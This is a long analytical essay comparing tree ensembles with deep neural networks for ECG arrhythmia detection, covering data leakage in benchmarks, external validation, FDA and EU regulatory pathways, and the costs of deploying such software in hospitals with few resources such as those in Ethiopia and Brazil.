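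Doctors may not be able to see some of the signal that networks use. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events* describes a network by Raghunath and colleagues that predicted death within a year with an AUROC of 0.88, and 0.85 among patients whose ECGs had been read as normal. The ordinary diagnostic categories therefore leave out a lot of information. Tree ensembles might still work on those patients, because a forest can distinguish a QRS of 115 ms from one of 85 ms even though both are "normal".

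How much accuracy tree ensembles give up on a condition depends on how well the listed measurements capture its diagnostic criteria, not simply on whether textbook criteria exist. Heart attacks with ST elevation have clear criteria, yet Kalmady and colleagues' network still outperformed XGBoost on them by 7.1 points. Intervals and irregularity are easy to put into numbers, but the shape of an ST segment across twelve leads and the shape of the QRS in a wide-complex tachycardia are harder.

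### Why 99% accuracy can mean very little

Many papers on arrhythmia report accuracies of 98% or 99%, for both neural networks and tree ensembles. *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 122 studies from 2017 to 2024, chosen mostly for how often they are cited. Of these, 96 (78.7%) used data from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which a Boston hospital recorded between 1975 and 1979. The database contains about 109,000 heartbeats from only 47 patients.

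Only 37 of the 122 studies (30.3%) used different patients for training and testing. The others typically shuffled all the heartbeats and held some back for testing. A patient with 2,000 beats will then almost certainly have hundreds on each side of the split. One person's beats look much alike, because the electrodes, the position of the heart and any chronic disorder stay the same. This overlap, known as data leakage, means a model can do well in testing by recognising the patient, which doesn't help with new patients.

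One CNN in the review was tested both ways:

| | Same patients in training and testing | Separate patients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 88.3% |
| Sensitivity | 97.0% | 90.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 98.8% | 48.3% |

With new patients, about half of the model's alarms were false. Even its 88.3% accuracy is no better than always answering "normal" would achieve, because 89% of the beats count as normal in the half of the database that researchers usually reserve for testing.

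Leakage can inflate the accuracy of tree ensembles too. The review also lists a study of gradient-boosted trees and random forests that reported 98% accuracy on the same database, again without separating training patients from test patients. A long list of features can identify a person about as well as an ECG trace can. If a patient's beats all have a QRS of 143 ms and the same unusual axis, a few splits will isolate that patient's beats.

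Even the standard way of separating patients, which assigns 22 recordings to training and 22 to testing, has a small leak. Recordings 201 and 202 come from the same person, but one is in the training set and the other is in the test set.

Testing on separate patients also works badly when there are so few of them. Verma (2022), in *Development of Interpretable Machine Learning Models to Detect Arrhythmia*, first tested a CNN on held-out beats and then on five held-out patients. Accuracy rose from 94.1% to 98.7%, while the average precision, recall and F1 over the eight types of beat fell to between 55% and 70% for the better models. The five patients had no beats of three of the types, which could explain the low averages. Scoring software usually gives a type zero if the model predicts it even once and there are no true examples. A model with one stray prediction of each missing type could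 then average at most 5/8, or 62.5%, however well it did otherwise. We can't infer much from either the accuracy or the averages about how the CNN would do on new patients.

Verma found that neural networks did better than tree ensembles, but the random forest had only ten trees. This setup favors networks as much as the CardioForest paper's setup favors tree ensembles.

### Moving to another hospital

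A model can perform well on new patients and still fail on new equipment, or in a hospital where doctors label ECGs differently. External validation checks for this by testing the model on ECGs from hospitals or devices whose data was not used to build it.

*Automated detection of arrhythmias using a novel interpretable feature set* is one of the few studies of trees to report such a test. Its XGBoost model kept 159 of the original 654 features and sorted ECGs into nine classes. These are its F1 scores:

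| | Cross-validation | External data |
|---|---|---|
| All classes, weighted by size | 81% | 68% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 89% | 79% |
| Conduction blocks | 87% | 75% |

The paper's claim to match deep learning may hold within one database, but readable features evidently did not prevent a 10 to 13 point drop in performance elsewhere. Rudin hopes that people can spot a fault in an interpretable model, but this is little help if the fault is in how another hospital's recordings are converted into numbers.

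Neural networks also lose accuracy on external data. Silva and colleagues describe a network by Ran and colleagues, trained for 26 rhythm types, that got every label right on 86.7% of ECGs in its own data and 80% in external data. Pantelidis and colleagues' network lost far more on long QT intervals. Kalmady and colleagues had a better result when they left each of Alberta's two largest contributing hospitals out of training in turn. The network's average AUROC was 1.4 points higher than in the main test at one hospital and 1.3 points lower at the other. But the two hospitals belong to the same provincial health system and probably share more equipment and habits than hospitals in different countries do. The researchers did not run this check on XGBoost.

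There is no good evidence yet that either deep networks or tree ensembles keep their accuracy better on data from new sources. The 2020 competition is the closest to a direct test, and the networks kept much more of their accuracy than Wong and colleagues' trees did. But that tree model was a single entry with 18,950 features, most of them without clinical meaning, so its result is weak evidence of how a forest using ten standard intervals would perform.

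### A network against technicians

Accuracy on stored ECGs is weak evidence of how well a program would do the work that people do now. For arrhythmias, the strongest evidence about that work concerns DeepRhythmAI, a set of deep networks for recordings that patients wear for days at a time. Technicians normally review these recordings and report their findings to a doctor. Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, ran the program on 14,606 recordings, averaging 14 days each, and compared it with certified technicians. Panels of cardiologists then judged a random sample of 5,235 events that the program or the technicians had identified.

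| | DeepRhythmAI | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for critical arrhythmias | 98.6% | 80.3% |
| Missed critical arrhythmias per 1,000 patients | 3.2 | 44.3 |
| False alarms per 1,000 days of recording | 12 | 5 |

At that rate, about one patient in six would have a false alarm from a two-week recording, compared with one in fourteen with technicians. Many doctors would accept this to miss far fewer arrhythmias, but clinicians' complaints about false alarms suggest that some would not.

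The true sensitivities are probably lower for both, because the sample excluded any arrhythmia that both the program and the technicians missed. The program also analysed recordings after the event, so the study did not measure whether patients fared better. The result shows that an opaque model can outperform trained people at a real task, which is the kind of evidence London asks for. The study did not include a tree ensemble, however, so it does not show whether one could have done the same. No comparable study has tested any of the tree ensembles described so far.

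### Trees on top of a network

Combining deep learning with tree ensembles might let a hospital avoid choosing between them. ENCASE combined them in 2017, and *ECGomics*, a later paper from the same group, says that the expert features and the network's features carried complementary information.

The evidence is mixed on whether combining ECG measurements with a deep network raises accuracy. When Zvuloni and colleagues fed their measurements into the network, performance did not improve on any of the three tasks, which suggests that the network had already learned much the same information. But *Atrial fibrillation risk prediction from the 12-lead electrocardiogram* reports an AUROC of 0.909 for a model that combined measurements, a network's features and medical records, against 0.839 for the best single source. Zvuloni and colleagues attribute the gain to the network's earlier training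 on more than a million other ECGs. That training can't fully explain it, because by their account the pretrained network's features alone reached only 0.82.

Such early training is now common. A foundation model is a large network that developers train once on an enormous collection of data and then adapt to many tasks. Because the network no longer starts from nothing, it could erode the main practical advantage of trees, their need for fewer labelled ECGs. A team with an ECG foundation model won first prize in PhysioNet's 2025 competition on detecting Chagas disease (a parasitic infection that can damage the heart), according to Computing in Cardiology's *The George B. Moody PhysioNet/CinC Challenge*.

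Huang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Combining ECG Foundation Model and XGBoost to Predict In-Hospital Malignant Ventricular Arrhythmias*, used XGBoost to predict whether patients with a heart attack would develop a dangerous ventricular rhythm in hospital. Its features were the probabilities that ECGFounder, a foundation model trained on over ten million ECGs, gave for each of 150 diagnostic statements. The combination reached an AUROC of 0.801, compared with 0.720 for a CNN of the same design as ECGFounder trained only on the hospital's own patients.

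The comparison doesn't show that the trees produced this gain, because the CNN had only 140 patients with the arrhythmia to learn from, while the hybrid also benefited from ten million earlier ECGs. A fair comparison would have used ECGFounder itself, adapted to the new task without XGBoost. The hybrid's AUROC of 0.801 may also be too high. Huang and colleagues added features one at a time and kept the number that gave the best AUROC, 0.8014. This matches the final test result, which suggests that they chose the features using the test patients.

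The hybrid flagged only 10 of the 35 patients who developed the arrhythmia, along with 2 who did not. Its accuracy was 97.9%, barely above the 97.4% from predicting that no patient would develop the arrhythmia.

Huang and colleagues present the hybrid as interpretable because SHAP can rank its 116 remaining features, which have names such as "premature ventricular complexes" and "no P-waves found". A cardiologist can look for either on the trace, but each feature's value is the output of an opaque network rather than a measurement, and SHAP explains only how the trees used it.

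Some of the feature names cannot be literally accurate. One of the most influential features is "T wave amplitude has increased", and another that differed between detected and missed patients is "QT has lengthened". Both describe a change from an earlier ECG, but the model received only the first ECG after admission. ECGFounder must have learned to associate the phrases with something else in a single trace, and a doctor cannot tell what that is from the phrase or its SHAP value.

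## What regulators require

American regulators have already cleared deep networks for detecting arrhythmias, including DeepRhythmAI, which missed far fewer critical arrhythmias than technicians did. Opacity evidently does not prevent clearance, which counts against the fifth premise of the argument for trees, that tree ensembles are easier to get cleared. But trees could still be easier to clear, or Europe's newer rules could require explanations that developers cannot provide for a CNN.

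### How DeepRhythmAI reached the American market

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates software that diagnoses disease as a medical device. ECG software is usually in Class II, the middle of three risk classes. Before selling it, the manufacturer files a premarket notification, or 510(k), to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The product must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any technical differences must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness, but the manufacturer does not have to show that patients fare better.

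The FDA (2025) cleared a new version of DeepRhythmAI on 27 May 2025, 60 days after receiving the application. The predicate was an earlier version of the same program, and the main change was the added ability to analyse single-lead recordings. The public summary describes a proprietary algorithm that uses CNNs and transformers. Neither the clearance letter nor the summary discusses how a doctor might follow the algorithm's reasoning. Instead, the conditions of use limit the program's role. Qualified professionals must review and confirm its results, which must not be the sole means of diagnosis. Nobody may use the program in alarms or life-support systems.

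Other ECG programs took the same route. Anumana's algorithm looks for a low ejection fraction, a sign that the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Its review took 146 days, and the FDA classifies it as "machine learning-based notification software" (FDA, 2025). AccurECG labels arrhythmias by signal processing and "statistical classification", according to Innolitics, which republishes FDA records. Its method is simpler, but it also needed a 510(k). These cases are too few to show whether the FDA reviews simpler programs faster.

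Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, also pays for AI readings of ECGs. The rate for 2026 is about $136 per assessment, according to a company announcement reproduced by Hodson (2026).

### What a hospital can learn about a cleared network

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint, non-binding principles on what manufacturers should disclose. FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* defines transparency as how clearly a manufacturer communicates a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The logic is how the device reached a result, and explainability is how well a person can understand it. The regulators recommend sharing the logic when it is available and easy to understand, but they do not ask manufacturers to choose a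 model whose logic meets those conditions.

The table compares the principles with DeepRhythmAI's public summary.

| Subject | What the principles recommend | What the summary discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Purpose, users and patients | Arrhythmias in adults, from one or two leads, for review by professionals |
| Data | A description of the training and test data | A company database with "a large number of recordings" for testing, nothing about training |
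| Performance | Results, benefits and risks | Tests under two recognised standards, with "acceptable" results but no figures |
| Subgroups | Patients poorly represented in the data | Nothing |
| Limits | Known biases and failures | Restrictions on use, but no known failures |
| Monitoring | Plans and continuing updates | Nothing |
| Logic | The basis of an output, when available | The types of network |

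The FDA may have received figures that the summary leaves out, but a hospital could not estimate from the summary alone how many of the program's alarms would be false. It would have to look for studies such as the comparison with technicians, which is far more informative than the regulatory record. According to Innolitics, a later clearance, from December 2025, relied only on bench testing, in which the manufacturer runs the software on stored recordings and does not study doctors using it.

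A percentage for each subgroup would help only if the summary also gave the number of cases. If a program finds all n arrhythmias in a subgroup, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is

0.025^(1/n)

With 20 cases this is 83%, so the program could still be missing one case in six. With 100 cases it is 96%. Even a large database may contain very few episodes of ventricular tachycardia in women over 80, for example.

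The FDA's more detailed guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft marked "not for implementation". The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, interprets the draft as expecting developers to describe the model's architecture, validate it in representative populations, address bias and monitor performance after sale. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026.

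The final version of the FDA's guidance could give tree ensembles an advantage. Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance* reports that some commenters asked whether the guidance should cover only advanced types of AI. If the FDA narrowed it this way and counted tree ensembles as less advanced, their developers might have less to document. The current draft covers AI-enabled devices in general.

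The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets manufacturers of any type of AI-enabled device submit a plan for updates. Knobbe Martens, another law firm, describes the plan as setting out what the manufacturer will modify and how it will assess the changes. A forest needs such a plan as much as a CNN does, because retraining can change every tree in it.

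### An exemption for advice that a clinician can check

American law does reward software whose reasoning a clinician can check. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from device regulation altogether if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from equipment that records signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
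3. It gives a health professional recommendations or support for them.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional need not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition seems to suit a small decision tree well. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this condition. Developers should explain in plain language what the program is for, what inputs it needs, how they built and validated it, and what data they used. The program should also give the professional relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected values.

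This advice applies however complex the software is. The FDA accepts "AI/ML techniques" as a description of the general approach and does not require doctors to be able to work through every calculation. But in one of its examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth condition partly because users cannot learn which variables most influenced the recommendation. The FDA also wants users to understand what the inputs mean, as they would with QRS duration but probably not with a wavelet coefficient.

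A forest with a SHAP chart might therefore meet the fourth condition, as might a small neural network with a similar chart. For ECG software, the main obstacle is the first condition. The FDA treats the ECG waveform and the QRS complex as patterns, so any program that measures repeated complexes or detects arrhythmias from them remains a device. A CNN that takes the raw signal fails this condition, and so does a tree ensemble with its own measuring software.

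The FDA revised its clinical decision support guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Critics had argued that the 2022 version imposed conditions not in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual for the agency to make such changes without asking for public comment.

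The revision did not extend the exemption to programs that analyse ECG signals. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* shows that the 2022 version already used the ECG waveform as an example of a pattern, and the FDA kept that interpretation.

### A tree that uses only the printout

A developer could leave the measuring to a cleared ECG machine and build a tree that receives only the numbers on the machine's printout. This may seem to avoid the first condition, because the tree never processes the signal. Three of the FDA's examples and its general rule about measuring show how far this approach works.

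| Program | Does it analyse a signal or pattern? | Other obstacles | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the R waves and gives the intervals to a forest | Yes | Gives a specific diagnosis | Device |
| Diagnoses atrial fibrillation from five successive RR intervals in a patient's record | Yes | Gives a specific diagnosis | Device |
| Uses five such intervals to flag a possible irregular rhythm and recommend further tests | Yes | Gives a specific output | Device |
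| Uses ST changes from an ECG report, plus blood tests, to flag a possible heart attack | Apparently not | Specific and urgent | Device |
| Uses one printed PR interval to list possible causes of slow conduction | Unclear | None, if the developer discloses enough | Unsettled |

The examples with five RR intervals weaken the case for tree ensembles. The FDA calls these intervals a pattern because they are sequential measurements of a signal, even though the program takes them from a record, not a waveform, and a person could check them in seconds.

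The heart attack example is more encouraging, because the FDA apparently accepts that ST measurements from a report are not a signal or pattern. The FDA says readers can assume that the program in an example meets every condition unless otherwise stated, and this program fails only because it gives a specific output and supports an urgent decision. The FDA also says that isolated measurements at a single point in time generally do not form a pattern by themselves.

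A single PR interval from one report looks similar, but a printed value often summarises several beats. The FDA also excludes software that interprets the clinical relevance of a pattern. In its guidance, the FDA describes a continuum between single and continuous measurements but doesn't say where an ordinary ECG printout falls. A printed RMSSD would be even harder to classify because it is one number calculated from a series of intervals.

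CardioForest uses only printed measurements, but its developers want it to trigger immediate alerts, so it could not use the exemption however the FDA settled this question. The FDA considers that clinicians do not have time to review the basis of such an alert, and says that automation bias increases in urgent situations. The same reasoning would exclude a decision tree with three splits for ventricular tachycardia.

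The exemption might therefore cover a tree that offers a doctor several explanations for a few isolated measurements when nothing is urgent. A CNN on the raw signal can never qualify. But the tree's advantage comes from its inputs, and a neural network that used the same printed numbers could qualify too. The exemption also covers very little of what advocates want trees to do, since diagnosing most arrhythmias requires either a series of beats or a quick decision. Guidance is not binding law, so a developer relying on this argument would be wise to ask the FDA first.

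### European and British rules

Under Rule 11 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any product in Class IIa or above. Rule 11 does not distinguish between types of model, so a small tree and a CNN with the same purpose would be in the same class. The regulation also has no counterpart to the American exemption.

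The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems. As Allgårdh and colleagues explain, AI software for ECGs is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs such an outside assessment. The Act's definition of AI covers systems that learn from data, including tree ensembles, but not programs that follow only rules written by people. The software behind the old printout may therefore be exempt from these duties.

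Three articles of the Act, as adopted in 2024, deal with understanding a system's output:

- **Article 13** requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups and any features that help to explain its output.
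- **Article 14** requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it.
- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, and of the main elements of the decision.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires that users can interpret a system's output, but the text suggests that the model itself need not be interpretable. A doctor can interpret a score of 0.8 by knowing what it means and how often such scores are right. The Act also requires a description of features that explain an output only where they exist, a qualification that would be pointless if every model had to be interpretable. Advocates of trees can still argue that an output is hard to interpret without knowing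 the reasons for it.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only to systems listed in Annex III, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. The right does not cover a program that diagnoses arrhythmias, because such a program is normally high-risk on a separate ground, as a medical device. Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients, so Article 86 might cover a program that used ECGs to decide whom a hospital should treat first. The hospital would then have to explain the decision and the system's part in it, but not the network's weights.

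*Assisting clinical practice with fuzzy probabilistic decision trees* also appealed to the EU's data protection law. Its relevant restriction covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it should not apply where a doctor genuinely reviews the ECG and makes the diagnosis. A directly readable tree may well make it easier to comply with both laws, but neither law requires one to sell ECG software.

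Developers also have more time than they expected. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards for compliance were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, for products such as medical devices, according to the table of deadlines from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design later changes substantially, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

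The duties may also shrink, because the amendment lets the European Commission limit particular requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. Since the duties do not yet apply to medical devices, courts have had little chance to decide how much explanation an ECG program must provide under Articles 13 and 14.

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, which regulates diagnostic software under its own medical device rules. MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024) contains the same principles the FDA published, including advice to share a model's logic when it is available. British policy therefore also favours disclosure without requiring a particular type of model.

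### Should the law require interpretable models?

Lawmakers could go further and allow only interpretable models for diagnosis. One reason is that testing reveals only the faults that the test patients expose. Rieg and colleagues' tree cannot report atrial fibrillation in a 30-year-old with a normal heart rate, and a reviewer can see this by reading the tree. A similar fault in a CNN could go unnoticed if the test set contained no young patients with atrial fibrillation.

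Regulators also rely heavily on doctors as a safeguard. They cleared DeepRhythmAI on the assumption that professionals would confirm its results, and Article 14 depends on a person being able to recognise when to override a system. Doctors often accept wrong readings, so an unexplained label may not give them enough information to catch errors. An interpretable model could also help after an accident, because investigators could find the faulty rule and identify other patients it had affected.

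Such a law would first have to define "interpretable". A strict definition would exclude both CNNs and the forests that advocates recommend, while a loose one would accept any model that came with an explanation. Manufacturers could meet the loose definition with a persuasive chart or a fluent paragraph. In the Siena experiment, doctors rated wrong explanations almost as highly as correct ones. Allgårdh and colleagues also warn that current explanations can give false reassurance.

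The law could also lead to deaths, as London argues. Unless an interpretable program could match DeepRhythmAI, a ban would return its recordings to technicians, who would raise fewer false alarms but miss many more arrhythmias.

The alternative is to require evidence of performance from every program, however it works. This tests what matters to patients, and it can detect problems that readable features do not prevent, such as a tree ensemble becoming less accurate when it moves to another hospital. One of the Stockholm physicians asked for much the same thing, saying that validation mattered and that it should be clear "in which situations one may rely on that interpretation". The FDA may be moving in this direction for generative AI, since RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency is consulting on a "competency-based" approach.

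Under this approach, regulators do not yet require enough public evidence. A 510(k) compares a product with its predicate, so a manufacturer can build on an earlier clearance without publishing any sensitivity figures. For performance to replace interpretability as a safeguard, public summaries would need to include results from external hospitals, the number of cases in each subgroup, and later reports on how the program performed in use.

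On current evidence, requiring performance data is the better policy for arrhythmias, because studies have shown large differences in accuracy but have not shown that explanations improve doctors' diagnoses. Regulators could still adopt Rudin's weaker proposal, which is to ask manufacturers to report how well a simple, readable model performs on the same patients.

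## What hospitals with few resources need

Regulatory clearance is little use to a hospital that can't afford a program or keep it running. The sixth premise in the argument for tree ensembles is that they are cheaper to run, and advocates usually cite a processing time as support. CardioForest, for example, needs 8.3 milliseconds per ECG, but that excludes the time taken to measure its ten inputs, which the ECG machine supplies. Developers pay for training once, while running costs recur with every patient.

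### The work before the classifier

In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Cardiovascular Disease Using ECG Signals* (2023), Pham, Egorov and colleagues timed both steps on a desktop computer. They trained XGBoost and two CNNs, one of them a ResNet, on recordings from PhysioNet's 2017 and 2020 competitions.

| Model | Preparing the data | Classifying | Total | Training energy, 2017 data | Training energy, 2020 data |
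|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1,717.6 ms | 0.2 ms | 1,717.8 ms | 42 Wh | 286 Wh |
| ResNet | 13.5 ms | 18.8 ms | 32.2 ms | 44 Wh | 223 Wh |
| Plain CNN | 13.5 ms | 27.5 ms | 41.0 ms | 77 Wh | 396 Wh |

XGBoost classified almost a hundred times faster than the ResNet but took about 53 times as long overall because its features had to be computed first. They came from tsfresh, a general-purpose library that computes hundreds of statistics for any series of numbers, and the team had already dropped the slowest ones. The most important group of features consisted of Fourier coefficients, and the next counted how many samples lay far from the average, so the model was no easier for a cardiologist to understand than the CNNs. It was also less accurate than both of them.

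Other features take much less time to compute. In the same study, finding the R waves and plotting the RR intervals took only 34 ms, so a forest that used a few RR features would take about as long as the ResNet. The computer also had a graphics card, which speeds up networks far more than it speeds up feature extraction, so the network's speed advantage would probably be smaller on an ordinary processor.

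The ResNet used the least energy on the 2020 data, but XGBoost used slightly less on the 2017 data, and the plain CNN used more than XGBoost both times. Pham and colleagues are therefore only partly right to call the two CNNs the most energy-efficient models. The amounts are tiny, since 286 Wh would run a two-kilowatt kettle for less than nine minutes. Foundation models take far more energy to train. *Efficient Neural Architectures for Real-Time ECG Interpretation on Limited Hardware* (Mbilinyi, Moller-Hansen and colleagues, 2025) cites one with 311 million weights that took two weeks to train on four high-end graphics processors, though a hospital that downloads the finished model does not have to repeat that training.

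Even 1.7 seconds is fast enough for a single patient, because the ECG itself takes ten seconds to record. For a service that reads 8,000 ECGs a day, one such desktop would need less than four hours to process each day's recordings with XGBoost and just over four minutes with the ResNet.

### Networks for phones and small chips

Mbilinyi and colleagues compared five CNNs on 12-lead ECGs from Germany, China and the United States. These are the results on PTB-XL, the German database, where each ECG can have several of five broad labels:

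| Network | Weights (millions) | Time per ECG | Peak memory | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttiaNet | 0.15 | 0.79 ms | 48 MB | 0.99 |
| SimpleNet | 2.59 | 0.62 ms | 244 MB | 0.99 |
| ParallelCNN | 20.42 | 0.51 ms | 149 MB | 0.99 |
| ParallelCNNew | 22.99 | 0.63 ms | 237 MB | 0.99 |
| DeepResidualCNN | 5.90 | 1.16 ms | 77 MB | 0.64 |

The times come from a mid-range graphics card, which a small clinic is unlikely to have. If a cheap phone were a hundred times slower, the slowest network would still finish in about 0.12 seconds. ParallelCNN was faster than AttiaNet despite having 136 times as many weights, so the number of weights doesn't reliably predict speed.

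The accuracy figures are harder to believe. DeepResidualCNN won PhysioNet's 2021 competition, yet in this study it did little better than guessing. The training settings, which were the same for all five networks, probably did not suit it. Mbilinyi and colleagues suggest instead that it has too many weights, but two of the networks that scored 0.99 have more than three times as many. An AUROC of 0.99 is also well above the 0.93 or so that other CNNs have reached on this database, though those CNNs used finer labels.

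The team ranks the networks by an efficiency score:

0.6 × AUROC + 0.4 × (1 − resource cost)

Resource use is rated from 0 to 1 by averaging size, time and memory. A program that guessed at random and used no resources would get 0.70 on the study's score, almost the same as ParallelCNNew's 0.71, so the score is a poor basis for choosing what to buy. The study is still good evidence that small CNNs are fast.

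Trees have a stronger case on the tiny processors inside wearable monitors. Khalid and colleagues compared their LightGBM model with a CNN on an ESP32, a microcontroller that costs a few dollars:

| | LightGBM | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 350 KB | 4.2 MB |
| Working memory | 120 KB | 1.1 MB |
| Time per heartbeat | 8.1 ms | 95.2 ms |
| Energy per heartbeat | 95 µJ | 1,100 µJ |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.932 |

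These times include running the classifier but not computing the 40 features that LightGBM needs, 12 of which come from a wavelet transform. In the system that Khalid and colleagues describe, the wearable device computes the features and a server runs LightGBM, so the timings leave out the step that the device would perform. They also note that the CNN needs 1.1 MB of working memory, more than the chip's 520 KB, but report a running time on that chip without explaining how the network fitted.

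They also expect the energy saving to extend battery life more than tenfold, which could happen only if the device did nothing except classify heartbeats. By their figures, the CNN would use 110 joules to classify 100,000 beats a day, about 4% of the energy in a small 200 mAh battery. The true share is probably larger, because their figures work out to a power draw of 12 milliwatts, and an ESP32 chip normally draws several times that when awake. Even so, the sensor and the radio also need power, whichever model the device runs.

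A better-designed CNN might fit such a chip. AttiaNet's weights would take up 150 KB if stored at one byte each, less than half the size of the LightGBM model. Working memory is a harder problem, because with twelve leads the first layer produces 960,000 numbers, too many for the ESP32 unless the program processes the ECG in pieces. With one lead, as in many wearables, that layer would produce 80,000.

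Another approach is to use measured features only while training a network. Showrav, Lincoln and Hasan (2025), in *EXGnet*, trained a CNN with 17 measures of RR variability, then ran it on the raw signal alone. Its accuracy on one database was 98.76%, compared with 98.88% when it also received the features at run time. A device can therefore skip measuring these features and lose little accuracy.

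Tree ensembles need less computation than deep learning when the ECG machine has already made the measurements, or when a battery-powered chip needs only a few simple ones. They lose this advantage when the program has to compute hundreds of features first. On a phone or laptop, both kinds of model need so little computation that it should rarely decide the choice.

### Paper, old machines and prices

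Hospitals with few resources lack more important things than computing power. For *Healthcare Providers’ Perceptions and Multi-Level Determinants of Adoption* (2026), Boltena, El-Khatib and colleagues interviewed 31 clinicians in Ethiopia, where ten hospitals had been piloting an AI program for reading ECGs. The requirements for expanding the program included stable electricity, fast internet and digital ECG machines. A forest or a small CNN that runs on a phone or laptop can keep working when the internet connection fails. The written explanations that Khalid and colleagues designed would stop, because they come from a language model on a server.

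Many older ECG machines print only on paper. Zeidaabadi, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning ECG Image Platform for Cardiac Diagnosis and Risk Stratification*, trained deep networks on 1.1 million ECG images. The networks ranked patients by their risk of death about as well from photographs of ECGs as from the original images (0.83 against 0.82, on a scale like AUROC's). The abstract gives no figures for recognising an arrhythmia on the trace, so this is only indirect evidence that photographs would work for that.

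If the ECG machine prints the intervals on paper, a nurse could also type them into a phone that runs the tree, or follow a very small tree on a card. This would need no camera or signal processing, but it would fail if the printout lacked a measurement the tree needed. Rieg's 11-split tree, for instance, uses the variation in the RR intervals, which a printout may not give.

Tree ensembles would also be harder to use in a hospital with a mixture of old and donated machines. On PTB-XL, accuracy on rhythms depended more on which software took the forest's measurements than on whether the model was a forest or a CNN. The hospital would need to test a forest with each machine's measurements, and again after replacing a machine. CNNs can also lose accuracy on new equipment, but a CNN that takes the raw signal at least avoids differences between manufacturers' measuring programs.

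Licence fees have little to do with the cost of computing. Medicare pays roughly $136 for an AI reading, and at that price, reading 8,000 ECGs a day would cost more than a million dollars daily. The electricity to run Pham's slow XGBoost program on the same ECGs would cost well under a dollar. A manufacturer can charge as much for a tree ensemble as for a neural network, so a hospital should compare prices, including repairs and updates, rather than types of model.

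Hospitals also need funding that continues after a pilot ends. For *Policy, Financing, and Regulatory Barriers to Adopting AI-Powered Electrocardiography Interpretation* (2026), Boltena's team interviewed 25 Ethiopian officials, experts and hospital leaders, who said that funding depends largely on donors, that such programs have no dedicated budget, and that digital skills are in short supply. Ethiopia also had no specific policy on AI in health care. Switching from a CNN to a random forest would not solve any of these problems.

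### Sharing cardiologists in Brazil

The Telehealth Network of Minas Gerais, a public service in Brazil, deals with the shortage of cardiologists by sharing them among municipalities. It issues more than 8,000 ECG reports a day for over 1,400 municipalities in 14 states, and has read more than 11 million ECGs since 2005 (Abreu, Paixão and colleagues, 2026, *CODE-II*). 72% of the municipalities have at most 20,000 inhabitants and a single registered ECG machine, and about 85% of the machines are in primary care (Paixão, Soares and colleagues, 2026, *Tele-Electrocardiography and Mortality*).

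A local health worker records the ECG and sends it over the internet to a cardiologist, who writes the report. At least two cardiologists are on duty at all hours, and they also advise in live consultations. The median time to a report is 47 seconds for emergencies and about 41 minutes for routine cases.

The telehealth network has a little over 40 cardiologists, so each would have to read nearly 200 ECGs a day, even with no days off. Software could reduce this workload by picking out normal ECGs. Ribeiro, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *AI-ECG for Normal ECG Detection in a Large-Scale Telehealth Network*, tested a deep neural network on 10,369 ECGs as they arrived, without showing its answers to the cardiologists. At a strict threshold, 96.8% of the ECGs it labelled normal were normal, so 32 in every thousand labelled normal were abnormal. Whether this error rate is acceptable depends on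 which abnormalities were missed.

The abstract doesn't give the share of normal ECGs that the network found at this threshold, so we can't tell how much work it would save. At a second threshold, which the team chose to maximise F1, the F1 was only 0.483. About half of the service's ECGs are normal, so labelling every ECG normal would score about 0.67. The 0.483 figure may therefore be an error or refer to something else.

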